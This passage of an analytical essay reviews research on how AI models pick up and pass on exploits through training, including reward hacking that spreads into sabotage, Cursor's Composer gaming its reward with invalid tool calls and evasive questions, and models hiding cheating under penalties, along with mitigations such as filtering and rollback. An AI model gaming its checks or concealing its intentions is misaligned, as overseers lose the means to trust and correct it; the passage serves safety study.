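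Defences are at an early stage. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits could pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite strict filtering, though only two of five traits transferred strongly. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data often failed to stop the transfer, but a modified training method reduced it while preserving much of the intended learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight more tasks and proposes a method for finding hidden traits in a dataset.

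### Whether learning to cheat leads to wider misbehaviour

Training on exploits might also teach a model something broader than the exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a local shortcut can grow into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* partly supports this. After training on some exploits, models in the GPT-OSS family used other exploits more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

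In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. The misbehavior stopped when the researchers prevented the cheating, made safety training more varied, or used *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions permit the cheating so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with disobedience.

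Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and found that the models consistently cheated but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. One of the worst models misbehaved about 13% of the time on average across six tests, mainly because it did so 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague. Two of the four models also became more misaligned just from training on documents about the exploits, before any reinforcement learning.

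In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two models that had to discover exploits without being told about them. Both models came to cheat often and tried exploits in some new settings, but they showed essentially no wider misbehaviour. Telling them partway through training that cheating was unacceptable reduced the cheating only briefly. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of exploits rather than a general drive to get rewards. When an unfamiliar task required the models to search for a flaw, they often gave up after one attempt.

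Training will therefore probably pass on related exploits as well as the selected ones, but it is much less certain to cause wider misbehaviour. That seems even less likely when instances exploit a model error that none of them has noticed, because a model that doesn't recognise its work as cheating has less reason to learn to see itself as a cheat.

### Training on live use

Some developers now train on real use several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the method made Composer's edits 2.3% more likely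 to remain in users' code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.1%.

Composer found at least two exploits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward.

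Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users notice bad work, so each exploit reveals a flaw that developers can fix. This is the argument for keeping channels open and repairing the check, which seems to have worked in these two cases. But one of the exploits showed up as a fall in a number Cursor was already tracking, and an exploit that pleased users while doing harm elsewhere would look like an improvement.

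This speed makes delayed harm especially hard to deal with. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an exploit's harm appeared only after a week, Cursor could have released more than 30 versions by then. Each update presumably changes the model far less than a full round in the earlier example, so five updates wouldn't take an exploit from 0.1% to 76%. But a small advantage could still grow considerably over so many updates.

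### Training compared with a memory store

| | Shared memory store | Training on past use |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | As soon as another instance reads the note | About five hours for Composer, or until the next release for a model that changes less often |
| Reach | Instances that can read the store | Every copy of the new version, and possibly models trained on its output |
| Inspection | People can read the notes and trace who wrote them | People can search the training data but can't read the exploit in the weights |
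| Reversal | Delete the note and anything derived from it | Return to an earlier version or retrain |

Training usually passes on discoveries more slowly than a memory store, but it reaches instances that the store can't, and an instance can't choose to ignore its training. Evaluators also have to find the exploit by testing the instance in a situation that triggers it. With a memory store, they can compare the instance's behaviour with and without the notes.

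Changes from training can also be gradual enough to overlook. Shao and colleagues tested models that write their own practice problems and train on solving them. The models' safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, whereas the agent that learned from a memory of customer refunds changed suddenly. Another agent, which operated a computer, avoided phishing websites before it trained itself but not afterwards. As with repeated rounds of sharing, a developer should therefore compare each version with a fixed early version as well as the previous one.

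### What a developer can do

If a developer keeps the weights fixed, training passes on no discoveries while that version stays in service. But instances can then learn only through memory, and in the puzzle experiments by Lenton and colleagues, only training helped with unfamiliar rules. A developer can instead train less often. If it trains on accepted work once a year, the five rounds in the earlier example take five years.

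Holding data back before training gives auditors time to find exploits, but it doesn't reduce the growth from each round unless they find some. The delay also makes the data older. Jackson and colleagues want to train the same version that produced the data, because they think older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimizing. A delay therefore suits occasional training on selected transcripts better than continuous updates like Composer's.

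Filtering is the most promising option where someone can verify results independently of the flawed check. This verification is most useful on tasks with low honest pass rates, because exploits multiply fastest there. For problems that nobody can solve honestly, discarding every success is the safest filter. OpenAI plans to strengthen its filtering of AI-generated training data and to evaluate the alignment of models it uses only internally or to teach other models.

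Training against known exploits can reduce them, and sometimes related ones. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised tampering during reinforcement learning, cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Their penalty relied on a detector that caught every altered file. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) had less success with a vaguer check. The paper added about 15,000 examples of known exploits to the training data of a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. A model then trained against this reward model found mostly different exploits. Strong penalties can also teach models to conceal cheating. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model under greater training pressure kept cheating but hid its intentions.

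For a world model, each round of training against known errors is therefore likely to shift selection towards the remaining errors, so developers need to look for new exploits after every round as well as retest the old ones. OpenAI plans to set thresholds for when misbehaviour during reinforcement learning requires immediate containment, correction during the run or correction before the next run.

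Returning to an earlier version is the most reliable fix once an exploit is in the weights, but going back one version may not be enough. Suppose the developer in the earlier example notices the problem after three rounds, when 11% of attempts are exploits. The previous version still uses them 2.4% of the time, and the one before that 0.5%. To get back to 0.1%, the developer has to discard all three rounds, including everything useful the model learned in them. The developer also has to remove the exploits from its logs and memory stores before training again, or the next model will learn them from the same data. It can't roll back models that other companies have trained on the faulty version's published work.
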